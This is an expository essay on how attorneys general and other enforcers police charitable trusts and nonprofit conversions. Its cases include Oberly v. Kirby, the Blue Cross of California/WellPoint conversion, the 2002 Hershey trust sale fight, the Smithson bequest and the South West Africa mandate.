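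Marvel held that the attorney general has the "exclusive power" to bring actions to enforce charitable trusts, and he applied this rule to the institute. The reasons, which he quoted from a treatise, are that the people a charity may help are a large and shifting group, that none of them can prove that he will benefit, and that the charity would face endless litigation if each could sue. These reasons are strongest when the class is all mankind, but that is also when the most people would be left without a remedy if the attorney general lost interest. In this case the attorney general persisted. In 1984 the court decided that it would appoint new trustees itself, and the institute later became one of the largest private funders of medical research in the United States.

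In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court considered the standard directors must meet. The F.M. Kirby Foundation had 80% of its assets in shares of Alleghany, a company that Fred Kirby chaired. Federal tax law required it to sell most of them. In 1985 it swapped about 1.1 million Alleghany shares, at market prices, for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors, Fred and his three siblings, held large blocks of Alleghany stock, and the foundation never hired an investment bank to assess whether the deal was fair.

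The attorney general argued for applying trust law, under which a trustee who deals with himself can usually defend the deal only if it was fair and the beneficiaries agreed to it with full knowledge. The court applied corporate law instead, reasoning that the founder had chosen a corporation and that the law should respect his choice. Under that standard, a deal survives if independent directors approve it or if the interested directors prove to a court that both the price and the way they reached it were fair. The court found that both were fair in this case.

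The decision gives the attorney general the role that stockholders have in a business. The court said that if he does not challenge a deal, he "would effectively ratify it on behalf of the beneficiaries". He had objected that this made the beneficiaries' rights depend on the "inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that a ban on such deals would need the same official to enforce it. That is true, but a ban costs less to enforce because the attorney general has to show only who was on each side of the deal, while a dispute over fairness requires valuations and expert witnesses.

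The case also shows that a breach of a foundation's charter can go uncorrected for years when nobody is monitoring it. The charter required at least three members, who elected the directors, but Fred had been the only member for eleven years. The court said that a timely suit to make him appoint others would have succeeded, but nobody brought one. By the time his siblings sued in 1986, he had secretly filled the places with his wife and children. The attorney general joined the case only after the family had fallen out.

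Delaware still follows both decisions. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (2026) concerned a small foundation whose only director died in May 2022. His widow gave away about $80,000 in its name the next year, while it had no directors, and in 2025 she asked the court to backdate her appointment as director. The attorney general accepted the appointment but opposed the backdating, and a magistrate recommended refusing it.

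### The people who do the enforcing

The best evidence on the budget part of that protest is a 2016 report by Lott and colleagues, a joint project of Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation. They examined the law in 56 jurisdictions (the states, the District of Columbia and five territories), surveyed 61 offices, 92% of which responded, and interviewed officials in 39 of them. They collected the data in 2013 and 2014.

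By one count, about 355 lawyers and other staff worked on charities in 48 jurisdictions. The United States then had roughly a million public charities, or nearly 3,000 for each staff member.

| Full-time posts for charity oversight, 2013–14 | Share of 48 jurisdictions | Share of 41 attorney general's offices |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 31% | 39% |
| 1 to 2.9 | 21% | 22% |
| 3 to 4.9 | 15% | 15% |
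| 5 to 9.9 | 15% | 7% |
| 10 or more | 19% | 17% |

The figures for jurisdictions include other agencies, such as a secretary of state's office that registers fundraisers, so the right-hand column better shows who could bring a case like *Oberly*. Sixteen attorney general's offices had less than one full-time post. Slightly more than half of the offices surveyed said their staff had stayed the same size since 2008, and 31% said it had grown.

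The numbers are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the national count. The Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* uses the same data and suggests that resources may be an important correlate of enforcement. But the survey recorded which kinds of action an office took, not how many actions, so it is good evidence that offices had few staff and only indirect evidence that enforcement was weak. A small office can also borrow lawyers from other divisions for a big case.

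Most of these offices were not set up to judge whether a charity was keeping to a broad mission. Of the officials interviewed, 62% named fundraising abuses among their most common areas of enforcement, and 36% named governance. In 14 jurisdictions, the consumer protection division handled charity enforcement. Delaware still has a similar arrangement, and the state's director of consumer protection represented the attorney general in the Marks case.

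## Blue Cross of California: a charity's assets kept for charity

In the 1990s California officials obtained about $3 billion for charity from Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that had first offered $100 million. Blue Cross was a nonprofit corporation that dated from 1937 and existed to provide affordable medical cover. The state's corporations commissioner, who licensed health plans, did more to get the money than any other official, including the attorney general.

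Blue Cross nearly failed in the mid-1980s. Its chief executive, Leonard Schaeffer, cut the staff from 6,500 to 3,825 and returned Blue Cross to profit. By 1992 he wanted to raise money by selling shares, which a nonprofit cannot do. If the whole organisation had become a for-profit company, it would have lost the Blue Cross name, because the national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association did not let such companies hold its main licence.

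Blue Cross therefore asked the Department of Corporations in August 1992 to approve a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Stock Sale May Raise Record $400 Million* (1992), WellPoint would take over virtually all of Blue Cross's operations, including health plans with annual revenue of about $2 billion. Blue Cross would keep about 80% of the company, in 80 million shares with ten votes each. It dropped a plan to give its managers stock options after talks with the department, which then approved the deal without requiring any payment to charity. WellPoint sold its first shares to the public in January 1993.

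Blue Cross called this a "restructuring". California law required a nonprofit that became a business to pass its assets on to charity, but Blue Cross said it had not converted, because it was still a nonprofit and owned most of WellPoint.

### The claim on the assets

Consumers Union, the campaigning group now called Consumer Reports, opposed the deal, as did the California Medical Association. They argued that, in law, a nonprofit's assets belong permanently to its charitable purposes. Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101* states that a nonprofit that converts must therefore transfer the full value of its assets to another nonprofit with similar purposes. This resembles cy-près, since the money moves to a similar purpose when its holder stops pursuing the old one. The transfer requirement still applies if the nonprofit moves nearly all its assets into a subsidiary that runs them for profit.

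The charitable claim covered the insurer's whole value, including growth that came from Schaeffer's good management. Newspapers often described the debt instead as compensation for the years in which Blue Cross had paid no tax, an amount that might have been much less. The charitable claim is sounder, because a charity owes all its property to its purpose whether or not it ever saved any tax. Gary Mendoza, who became corporations commissioner in August 1993, took much the same view. "The public is an 80 percent holder in WellPoint, in effect," he told the San Francisco Chronicle.

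Blue Cross plans sold insurance to people who could pay for it, so one could object that they were never charities. Consumer Reports' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2013) answers that hospitals and civic groups put up the money for most early plans, and that nearly all the plans at first charged everyone the same rate regardless of health. The model law behind most state statutes also gave them "charitable and benevolent" status. But when the Texas attorney general argued that his state's plan was a charity, a trial court ruled in 1998 that it was not a charitable corporation, and he lost his appeals.

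Blue Cross of California settled, so no court ruled on the claim against it. This makes the settlement a weaker precedent than campaigners against OpenAI's restructuring have suggested, including Public Citizen in its *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta* and the coalition of nonprofits that KPBS (2025) describes.

### From $100 million to $3 billion

State legislators acted first, introducing a bill in 1993 that would have charged Blue Cross hundreds of millions of dollars retroactively. Blue Cross offered $5 million a year for 20 years, and legislators dropped the bill after reaching an agreement that summer. Accounts of its terms differ. An article in The American Prospect, by a co-director of Consumers Union's West Coast office, gives $5 million a year as the agreed minimum. The company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc* adds a lump sum of $100 million.

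Mendoza told Blue Cross in December 1993 that the agreement was not enough. In April 1994 he asked for at least $100 million that year and 40% of its WellPoint shares for a new foundation. Blue Cross countered with $125 million and 12 million shares, and argued that no statute entitled him to demand stock. In May he threatened enforcement action.

His position was awkward because the department had already approved WellPoint. It improved in mid-1994, when the national association began to let for-profit companies hold its main licence. Blue Cross could now become one and keep its name, but only if Mendoza approved the conversion. The dispute was also hurting the company. Schaeffer later wrote that it confused customers and worried shareholders. In September Blue Cross proposed giving all its remaining assets to a foundation.

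The argument then turned to who would run the foundation. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Plans to Use $2 Billion for Foundation* (1994) reported that Blue Cross's 19 directors would become the foundation's directors, and that Schaeffer would chair it while also sitting on WellPoint's board. Consumers Union objected that the foundation's tax category would let it fund election campaigns, and that money could go back to WellPoint for research. A foundation run by Blue Cross's directors might have complied with the letter of the settlement and still served WellPoint.

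Mendoza approved a revised plan in September 1995, as part of a merger between WellPoint and a rival, Health Systems International. The merger collapsed in December after the two chief executives fell out over their roles. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off* reports that Mendoza insisted Blue Cross still had to meet its obligation. Phillip Isenberg, who chaired the State Assembly's Judiciary Committee, urged him and the attorney general to sue for the full $3.3 billion if necessary. Blue Cross filed a new plan without the merger in February 1996 and completed it on 20 May.

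Law Insider's *Amended and Restated Registration Rights Agreement* (1997), a copy of a contract between the company and one of the new foundations, sets out the steps. Blue Cross became a for-profit company with the California HealthCare Foundation as its only shareholder. WellPoint then merged into it, leaving the foundation with 80.4% of the combined company and WellPoint's other shareholders with the rest.

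The second foundation, the California Endowment, was to end up with more than $2 billion, and most of its board members were new and independent. Former Blue Cross directors kept a majority on the HealthCare Foundation's board, but its charter barred it from politics and lobbying, and only the attorney general could approve a change to these protections.

The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) put the two endowments at about $3 billion. Consumer Reports puts them at more than $3.2 billion, close to the estimates for the abandoned merger plan. Much of the money was in WellPoint shares, so the total depended on the share price. On either figure, the charities received about 30 times the first offer.

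### What the insurer was worth

A rule that the full value must go to charity gives little protection if someone sets the value too low. Managers who expect to own part of the new company gain from a low valuation, and a charity has no stockholders to demand a higher one. The American Prospect article lists four earlier conversions of health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that provide care through their own networks of doctors and hospitals.

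| HMO | Value at conversion | Later market value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | $360,000 | $45 million | Under 1 year |
| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 | $20 million | About 2 years |
| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million | $40 million | About 1 year |
| Family Health Plan | $38 million | $135 million | 2 years |

Some regulators had counted only tangible property, leaving out the brand, the contracts with doctors and the list of subscribers. The article's author was a campaigner, and the later values may include growth and new investors' money, but neither is likely to explain why PacifiCare was worth 125 times as much within a year.

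California's regulators had begun to do better with Health Net, another HMO, which valued itself at $104 million in 1991. The department rejected the figure, competitors started bidding, and a new foundation eventually received $300 million and 80% of the shares. But 33 executives bought the other 20% for $1.5 million, and by April 1996 those shares were worth about $315 million.

Blue Cross proposed to value its stake in WellPoint at the market price, which was $27.625 a share in September 1994 and made the stake worth $2.2 billion. The department wanted to put the company up for sale instead. That made sense, because a buyer usually pays more per share for control of a company than an investor pays for a small holding.

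The bids supported the department's position. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint, Health Systems Expected to Announce Deal* (1995) reported an offer of $35 to $40 a share from the buyout firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts and one of $45 from Blue Shield of California, a nonprofit insurer. Blue Shield then raised its offer to $4.8 billion for the whole company, valuing the charity's 80% at about $3.8 billion.

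Blue Cross's directors chose the merger with Health Systems over Blue Shield, although Mendoza urged them to reconsider. One source told the newspaper that the merger appealed to WellPoint partly because it guaranteed Schaeffer a job. Another said Blue Shield had no committed financing. It is therefore hard to say whether the charity lost money, but some of the people who decided how to use its stake were managers whose jobs depended on the choice.

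The final settlement avoided the need for an exact valuation by giving the charities shares as well as cash. If the market had undervalued WellPoint, the charities would gain when the price rose. But they did not get everything a controlling owner might have got, because whenever the HealthCare Foundation asked to register shares for sale to the public, WellPoint could buy them first at their recent average market price, with no premium for control.

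### Money without control

The settlement kept the money for charity but gave up charitable control of the insurer. Law Insider's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) required the HealthCare Foundation to transfer enough of its WellPoint shares to a Delaware trust company that it never held more than 50% of the votes itself. The limit fell to 20% in May 1999 and to a much lower ceiling in May 2001. The foundation kept the dividends and could order the trust company to sell the shares, but the trust company had to vote for the directors nominated under WellPoint's procedures. On most other questions, it had to vote the same way as the remaining shareholders. Wilmington Trust's *Schedule 13G* (1996) records that it held 30.4% of WellPoint's stock on these terms within weeks of the conversion.

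The national association had required this independence as a condition of using the Blue Cross name. A filing at the FEC, the federal election regulator, lists the State of California among the interests that WellPoint's charter and licence were meant to keep from gaining control. The foundation accepted the terms, and with them less say over how the insurer treated patients, because the name made its shares more valuable and so gave it more money to give away.

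The public's loss from this depends partly on how charitable the insurer still was. Mendoza thought it had done little for the public in 1993. The California Medical Association calculated that WellPoint's HMO spent 73% of its revenue on care in 1995, against 96.8% at Kaiser, a large nonprofit rival. WellPoint disputed the comparison because the two kept their accounts differently. A nonprofit still owned 80% of WellPoint in 1995, so nonprofit ownership had not by itself made the company behave like a charity.

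The evidence on conversions in general is mixed. Hall and Conover found little sign that they made care less affordable or accessible, according to a summary in the Milbank Memorial Fund's *In This Issue*. Doctors and hospitals suffered most, because the converted plans forced them to offer deep discounts. *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, an economic study of conversions in 11 states, found that where the converting plan had a large share of the market, both it and its rivals raised premiums. These findings are compatible, since a statewide average can hide increases in markets where one insurer is strong.

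State officials also found it harder to keep the insurer's money in California. WellPoint merged with Anthem, an Indiana-based insurer, in 2004. California Healthline's *State Officials Probe Payment From Blue Cross to WellPoint* reports that the California subsidiary later paid its parent a dividend of $950 million, although officials believed the limit was $141 million. They had to rely on a three-year agreement from the merger, because the charitable claim had ended with the settlement. Meanwhile, the two foundations were making grants of more than $200 million a year.

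### Conversion laws

A 1995 California statute, modelled on the Blue Cross settlement, set rules for reviewing HMO conversions and keeping their assets for charity. Other states passed similar laws, many of them for hospitals. In *Structuring Health Insurance Markets*, Isenberg cites a 1998 review of hospital conversion laws in 14 states. All 14 required the parties to notify the state, 12 required a public hearing, and 10 required approval by the attorney general or another agency.

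Such laws involve the enforcer before the assets are transferred. Consumers Union's model act would also have covered the Blue Cross "restructuring", because it counts as a conversion any transfer of control over 10% of a nonprofit's assets or $5 million, whichever is less. Nevada shows what can happen without a proper review. Its regulators let the state's Blue Cross plan merge with Colorado's in 1996 without valuing it. When the combined plan converted three years later, Colorado's foundation received $155 million and Nevada got $1.5 million.

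Some regulators have kept the insurer itself nonprofit. Maryland lawmakers made the company prove that a conversion was in the public interest. In 2003, the state's insurance commissioner rejected WellPoint's $1.3 billion bid for CareFirst, a nonprofit Blue Cross company. He found that the price was too low and that CareFirst's board had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Regulators in Washington and Alaska refused another conversion in 2004, and a Washington court upheld that state's decision. California could have protected the insurer's purpose in this way only by reversing an approval it had already given.

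A conversion law does not protect the money from the state itself. In 2002 New York's legislature allowed Empire Blue Cross to convert but directed 95% of the proceeds, about $2 billion, to higher pay for hospital workers, whose union then backed the governor. Consumers Union won standing to sue but lost in the state's highest court in 2005. California nearly did something similar in the mid-1990s. Yates and David, of the California Wellness Foundation, recall that a bill to move the assets of every such health foundation into one large public foundation passed the State Assembly but not the Senate.

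## The Hershey trust: enforcement for local interests

In the Blue Cross dispute, California's officials pursued money for charities that would serve Californians, so the officials' voters and the charities' beneficiaries were largely the same people. The two groups differed in Pennsylvania in 2002, when a charitable trust for a children's boarding school planned to sell the Hershey chocolate company, which it controlled. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the town that depended on the company.

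### The school, the company and the town

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine, who had no children, founded the school for orphan boys by a deed of trust in 1909. In 1918 he gave the trust most of his fortune, including company shares worth $60 million. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, set out the terms. The school had to be in Derry Township, where Hershey had built a town around his factory. Orphans from the three nearest counties had first claim on places, followed by those from the rest of Pennsylvania and then the rest of the country. The deed "exclusively devoted" the trust's income to the school. It let the trustees choose the investments and did not require them to keep the company. Later changes opened the school to girls and to children of all races.

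By 2002 the trust owned about a third of the Hershey company but had 77% of the votes, because some shares carried extra votes. The trust was worth $5.8 billion, and 57% of that was in Hershey shares. Holding so much in one company was risky. If ten companies' shares have the same expected return and variance, and their returns are independent, a fund split equally among them has the same expected return as a fund invested in one, but a tenth of the variance. American trust law therefore usually expects trustees to diversify. Pennsylvania was more lenient, because its 1999 statute exempted existing trusts from the explicit duty to do so.

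### From the announcement to the abandoned sale

On 25 July 2002 the Wall Street Journal revealed the planned sale. It also reported that Fisher's office had urged the trustees to diversify, though not to sell the company. In a press release quoted in Education Week (2002), the trustees said they had a responsibility to "diversify and protect the assets of the trust".

Residents began a "Derail the Sale" campaign. Six former trustees and the school's alumni association opposed the plan, and so did both main candidates for governor, Republican Fisher and Democrat Ed Rendell. Fisher asked the trustees to find another way to diversify. When they refused, he asked the Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts in Pennsylvania, to make any sale subject to its approval, and then to forbid a sale in the meantime.

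Fisher's main witness at the hearing on 3 September was Richard Zimmerman, a former head of the company. He predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close the less efficient plants, perhaps starting with the old factory in Hershey. The trustees' investment adviser testified that their portfolio was twice as risky as a typical university's, but admitted that it had always produced enough income for the school. The next day Judge Warren Morgan granted an injunction that barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale but let the bidding continue.

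While the trustees' appeal was pending, the chewing-gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion. On 17 September the trustees met for ten hours and voted ten to seven to reject every bid. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home.

The Commonwealth Court upheld the injunction the next day by four to one. The majority in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002) asked only whether Morgan had "apparently reasonable grounds" for keeping things as they were until he could hear the case in full. It did not decide whether an attorney general could block a lawful sale to protect a town. Judge Pellegrini dissented, arguing that no statute let the attorney general act as a co-trustee and that his protective powers had to serve the settlor's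 wishes. In October Morgan lifted the injunction and ordered the trustees to give the attorney general prompt notice of any future plan to sell control.

Fisher ran television advertisements claiming that he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs, but he lost the election by almost ten points. A week later he announced that ten trustees would leave the board, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Their four replacements all came from central Pennsylvania.

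### Pupils, townspeople, workers and voters

The deed gave the fund to the pupils, who stood to gain if it became larger and safer. The 1,300 or so already at the school had little to lose either way. In 1999 the trustees had told Morgan's court that their accumulated income, about $750 million, was more than the school would ever need. Morgan refused to let them spend some of it on a research institute because the founders had not intended one. The children with most to lose in 2002 were therefore those the school had not admitted, since a larger fund could have paid for more places. The school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963.

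Neither those children nor former pupils could sue. According to Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School and Hershey Trust Company*, the alumni association complained to the attorney general that the trust was neglecting orphans, and his investigation led to a 2002 agreement on running the school and the trust. After the agreement was modified in 2003, the association sued to restore the original terms. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2006 that the association had no standing. The pupils' interests thus depended on the attorney general and the trustees, who were on opposite sides in 2002.

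The townspeople feared for their jobs, their tax revenue and the town's character. "If Hershey goes away, we lose that identity," a township supervisor later told Florida Trend. But the deed gave the town no share of the fund. Hershey had set up a separate foundation to train its residents and another trust to subsidise its public schools, which suggests that he knew how to make the town a beneficiary when he wanted to. Morgan, however, concluded from the same history that Hershey had cared about both the children and his community.

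Many of the company's 13,700 workers had reason to fear a takeover, although Wrigley's promise might have protected some of them. The trust kept the company, but in 2007 Hershey still announced that it would cut 1,500 jobs, or 12% of its workforce, and open a factory in Mexico. Nobody can know whether a new owner would have cut more.

Most of the state's voters had no direct stake in the school or the company, but they would choose the next governor. Fisher denied that his candidacy had influenced him. His motives cannot be proved, and Rendell's opposition to the sale suggests that any candidate would have felt the same pressure.

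### Evidence from the share price

Klick and Sitkoff tried to measure what the trust lost. They used an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return one would have expected without it. To estimate the expected return, they took the 100 trading days before the announcement and fitted a line:

expected Hershey return = λ + φ × market return

The market return is the return on the S&P 500, λ is a constant, and φ measures how strongly Hershey's shares usually moved with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

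| Date in 2002 | News | Change in share price | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Planned sale revealed | $62.50 to $78.30 | −0.2% | +25.5% |
| 4 September | Injunction granted | $75.60 to $72.51 | +0.6% | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Sale abandoned | $73.81 to $65.00 | −0.2% | −11.8% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the first and last of these changes. The July rise was 21 times the standard deviation, or typical size, of Hershey's daily abnormal returns. Three competitors' shares also rose unusually that day, but Hershey's rise was still 22.6% after adjusting for this. The evidence for the injunction's effect is weaker. The shares had a positive abnormal return of 3% the next day, and the fall was not statistically significant at the usual threshold when compared with 600 randomly chosen days.

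Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost all shareholders $2.7 billion, of which the trust's share was about $850 million. These figures look too high because they apply the 25.5% rise to the company's value after the jump, $10.7 billion, instead of its lower value before it. Using the earlier value gives a loss of about $2.2 billion for all shareholders and $700 million for the trust. The trust's loss is still more than $500,000 for each pupil then at the school.

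An event study can show that investors thought the shares were worth more if the company was for sale, but not why they thought so. They may have expected a buyer to run Hershey better, combine it with another business, cut jobs or pay too much. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the reason makes no difference to the trust, which could have taken the money in any case. That is correct, but it does not support their broader claim that blocking the sale made society poorer. If some of the gain would have come from dismissing workers, the calculation should include those workers' losses, which the share price does not reflect.

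The study also cannot separate Fisher's influence from the town's, because the trustees themselves voted to abandon the sale under pressure from both. The estimate also excludes the remaining risk of concentrating the trust's investments in one company. By July 2016, Hershey accounted for more than two-thirds of the trust's investment holdings, according to Fortune (2016).

### The case for the attorney general

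Fisher's lawyers argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. PLANSPONSOR reported that his deputy told the appeal court the trustees owed a duty to the public at large as well as to the school. Morgan largely agreed, holding that the attorney general could ask whether a trustee's use of a power was "inimical to the public interest", even if the deed allowed it. The trustees answered that the public benefits from a charity when it achieves its particular purpose, and that the jobs its investments support are not part of that benefit.

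The trustees had the better argument. If Fisher was right, an attorney general could make any charity with a large stake in a local business manage that investment for the workforce's benefit, whatever the charity's founder had written.

Other parts of Fisher's case were stronger. An injunction would only delay a sale, which could not be undone, and the school did not urgently need the money. Hershey had kept control of the company in the trust until he died in 1945, and for decades afterwards the trustees all lived in or near the town. It was reasonable to ask whether he would have wanted them to sell, though Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* points out that he had considered selling the company more than once.

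The legislature then sided with Fisher, passing a law that his office had begun drafting during the dispute. Since November 2002, trustees of Pennsylvania charities have had to consider how their investment decisions affect a community that depends on a business they hold. Before selling control of a public company that came from the settlor, they must notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary, on grounds that include the company's survival.

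This law gives democratic support to weighing community effects and would help an attorney general in a future case, but it does not show that Fisher already had the power he claimed. The Herald-Standard's *Judge issues temporary restraining order against Hershey sale* described the proposal as releasing trustees from a "perceived duty" to maximise the trust's value, which suggests the existing law was at best unclear. The legislators also answered to the same voters as Fisher. "We have to be active and protect our economic assets," the state senate's majority leader said, although the assets belonged to a trust for poor children.

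### Parochialism

In *Whose Public?*, the legal scholar Evelyn Brody (2004) calls this kind of enforcement parochialism. She argues that a charity serves the beneficiaries its founders and managers chose, who may not be the attorney general's constituents. Voters elected the attorney general in 43 states when she wrote, and she mentions the reputation these officials have for wanting to become governor. A larger staff would not have changed whose interests Fisher chose to defend, although critics usually complain that attorneys general have too few staff to enforce charity law.

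Brody gives other examples. Sailors' Snug Harbor, an old retirement home for seamen in New York, wanted to move to North Carolina. New York's attorney general objected, although three-quarters of the residents had been born abroad and fewer than 15% had lived in New York City before entering the home. A court allowed the move in 1972. Banner Health, an Arizona nonprofit, sold nursing homes in North and South Dakota and planned to spend the proceeds in other states. Both states' attorneys general tried to keep the money in their states, and Banner paid $1 million to settle with North Dakota. When a hospital system around Kansas City agreed to sell its assets, the attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas sued, and each state got its own foundation.

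These officials had some justification, because local people had often supported the charities with gifts and tax exemptions. But Brody points out that no state regulator has an interest in looking after the beneficiaries of a national or international charity.

If the Hershey trust had existed to treat malaria wherever it occurs, its patients could not have voted in Pennsylvania, and few would have heard of the case. Only the trustees could have argued for them in court if the attorney general had blocked the sale to save local jobs.

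A charity for all humanity would be even more exposed to pressure from a local attorney general. The Hershey trustees could point to a deed that reserved the income for one school. Trustees for humanity would have no such defence, because local residents are part of humanity and an attorney general could present almost any local benefit as serving the charity's purpose. The benefits California obtained in its attorney general's 2025 agreement with OpenAI raise the same difficulty. A judge can overrule an attorney general who favours local interests, as the New York court did over Snug Harbor, but only if the trustees are willing to keep litigating, and Hershey's trustees gave up the day before the appeal court ruled.

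## Trusts with a state as trustee: Smithson's bequest and the South West Africa mandate

Hershey's trustees and Pennsylvania's attorney general both had to answer to a court. When a sovereign state is the trustee, the attorney general is usually that state's own lawyer, and nobody can sue the state without its consent. The United States became a trustee when it accepted Smithson's bequest for the spread of knowledge. It lost most of the money and replaced it eight years later. South Africa agreed to govern South West Africa for the good of its inhabitants, and stayed for more than forty years after the body supervising it was dissolved.

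### Smithson's gift to the United States

James Smithson, an English chemist who never visited America, left his fortune to a nephew and, if the nephew died childless, to the United States to found an institution in Washington for "the increase and diffusion of knowledge among men". The nephew died without heirs in 1835, according to EBSCO. An English court was unlikely to object to the purpose, and one later upheld Gilchrist's gift for learning "in every part of the world".

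American politicians were less sure that their government could be a trustee. Senator John C. Calhoun thought it demeaning for the United States to act as a private person's executor. He and others also feared that the gift would let rich individuals influence federal policy, according to We're History's *The Strange Career of the Smithsonian Institution*. Air & Space Magazine's *When Congress Looked James Smithson's Gift Horse in the Mouth* describes how a judiciary committee got around the constitutional doubts by arguing that Congress could accept the money as *parens patriae* for the District of Columbia. This was the protective role that English monarchs claimed over charities. Congress therefore became the charity's protector as well as the trustee's legislature.

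Congress accepted the gift in July 1836, and President Andrew Jackson sent the diplomat Richard Rush to England to claim it. Rush sailed home in 1838 with 104,960 gold sovereigns, worth more than $500,000 once melted down, as *Smithsonian Institution created* recounts. The Treasury put most of the money into bonds issued by Arkansas, which had been a state for two years, and Arkansas later stopped paying.

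If a private trustee had lent most of a charity's fund to one risky borrower, an attorney general could have asked a court to make the trustee repay it. Here the United States government had made the loan, and its attorney general was its legal adviser, so he would have had to sue his own client.

John Quincy Adams, a former president serving in the House of Representatives, took up the cause instead. He led the search for the best use of the bequest for 11 years, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, and he pressed Congress to restore what the bonds had lost, with interest. He had no more legal right to the money than any other American, so he relied on speeches, his reputation and his colleagues' votes.

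Congress finally made good the loss in August 1846, by means of a fiction. In the U.S. Congress's *An Act to establish the "Smithsonian Institution"*, legislators treated the whole fund as a loan to the Treasury at 6% a year since 1 September 1838, when the money had arrived. The interest owed up to 1 July 1846 was therefore:

$515,169 × 6% × 7⅚ years = $242,129

The institution could spend this sum on its buildings and early costs, and after that could spend only the yearly interest. The Treasury kept the bonds as security for what it paid out, so taxpayers now carried the risk that Arkansas would never pay. The remedy was close to what a court might have ordered. It used simple interest, and annual compounding would have added about $56,000.

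The Act also created a board of fifteen regents to run the institution. Nine were office-holders, including six members of Congress, and Congress elected the other six. The board had to report to Congress at every session. The attorney general was a member of the institution, along with the president and other officials, but had no special power to supervise it. Congress also kept the right to amend or repeal the Act, so a later Congress could have undone the repair by an ordinary vote.

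### A territory held on trust

After the First World War, the victorious powers had to decide what to do with Germany's colonies. South Africa wanted to annex its neighbour, German South West Africa, now Namibia, but President Woodrow Wilson opposed annexation. As a compromise, selected states would govern the territories on behalf of the League of Nations. The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, called the well-being and development of the inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilization".

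The League's Council confirmed South Africa's mandate on 17 December 1920. The International Commission of Jurists (1966) explains that the mandate formally belonged to the British king and that South Africa exercised it for him. South Africa had to promote "to the utmost" the well-being and social progress of the inhabitants.

McNair (1950), then a judge of the International Court of Justice, thought in *Separate Opinion by Sir Arnold McNair* that the closest private-law comparison to the mandates was the English trust, especially a trust for the public or for a public purpose. He warned against importing private law "lock, stock and barrel", but thought that its general principles shed light on the mandates. One of them was that a trustee may not absorb the trust property into his own. McNair added that the law would prevent the trustee from doing so, which in an English trust requires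 someone to go to court.

The League had planned a good deal of supervision. South Africa had to send the Council a yearly report, which a commission of independent experts examined, and could not change the mandate's terms without the Council's consent. Any dispute with another League member about the mandate would go to the Permanent Court of International Justice if negotiation failed.

In 1928 William Rappard, one of the commission's experts, said he knew of no more depressing reading than parts of South Africa's report, whose writers seemed to lack "human sympathy for the Natives". But the commission could only advise the Council, and the Council normally needed a unanimous vote, including South Africa's. The trustee could therefore veto its own supervisor's formal decisions, though no state with a mandate seems to have done so.

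The League dissolved itself in April 1946. Its successor, the United Nations, had a new trusteeship system, but South Africa refused to place the territory under it. South African lawyers argued that the mandate had been a contract with the League and had ended when the League did. The International Court, which had replaced the Permanent Court, rejected this argument in a 1950 advisory opinion. It held that the mandate survived and that South Africa should report to the UN General Assembly. The opinion was not binding, and South Africa did not comply.

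McNair disagreed with his colleagues about the reports but thought another form of control remained. He wrote that every state that belonged to the League when it ended still had "a legal interest in the proper exercise of the Mandate" and could take South Africa to court. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Wellington Koo* (Koo, 1966) later quoted this passage.

### Ethiopia and Liberia in court

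In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, two African states that had belonged to the League, asked the International Court to declare that the mandate was still in force and that South Africa had broken it by imposing apartheid. They sought no damages. Their counsel, Ernest Gross, told the judges that they were not pursuing any "narrow material or selfish interest", as *Public Interests in the International Court of Justice* reports.

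In 1962 the court decided by eight votes to seven that it could hear the case. The majority said that League members had "a legal right or interest" in South Africa's duties to the inhabitants. The parties then argued about apartheid itself over 99 public sittings, with evidence from 14 witnesses.

On 18 July 1966 the fourteen judges divided seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender, used his casting vote to reject the claims without ruling on apartheid. The bench had changed since 1962. Sir Zafrullah Khan, a judge from Pakistan, did not sit, and a hostile 1966 article on South African History Online alleges that he had stepped aside under pressure.

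The majority's reasoning in the International Court of Justice's *South West Africa (Ethiopia v. South Africa)* (1966) depended on the view that South Africa owed its duties about how it governed the inhabitants to the League as a body. South Africa had accepted the mandate "on behalf of the League" and had to satisfy the Council, not each member. A member could complain in the Council or the Assembly, but it had no right of its own to "invigilate the sacred trust". A few provisions of the mandates did give rights to other states or their citizens, but the only such right in this mandate was the freedom of missionaries from League countries to enter the territory, travel and live there.

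On this view, the dispute clause did not help Ethiopia and Liberia, because a clause that lets a state bring a case does not give it the substantive right it needs to win. The majority pointed to treaties of the same period that protected minorities in eastern Europe and expressly let individual members of the Council sue. The people who drafted the mandates knew about this method and had not used it.

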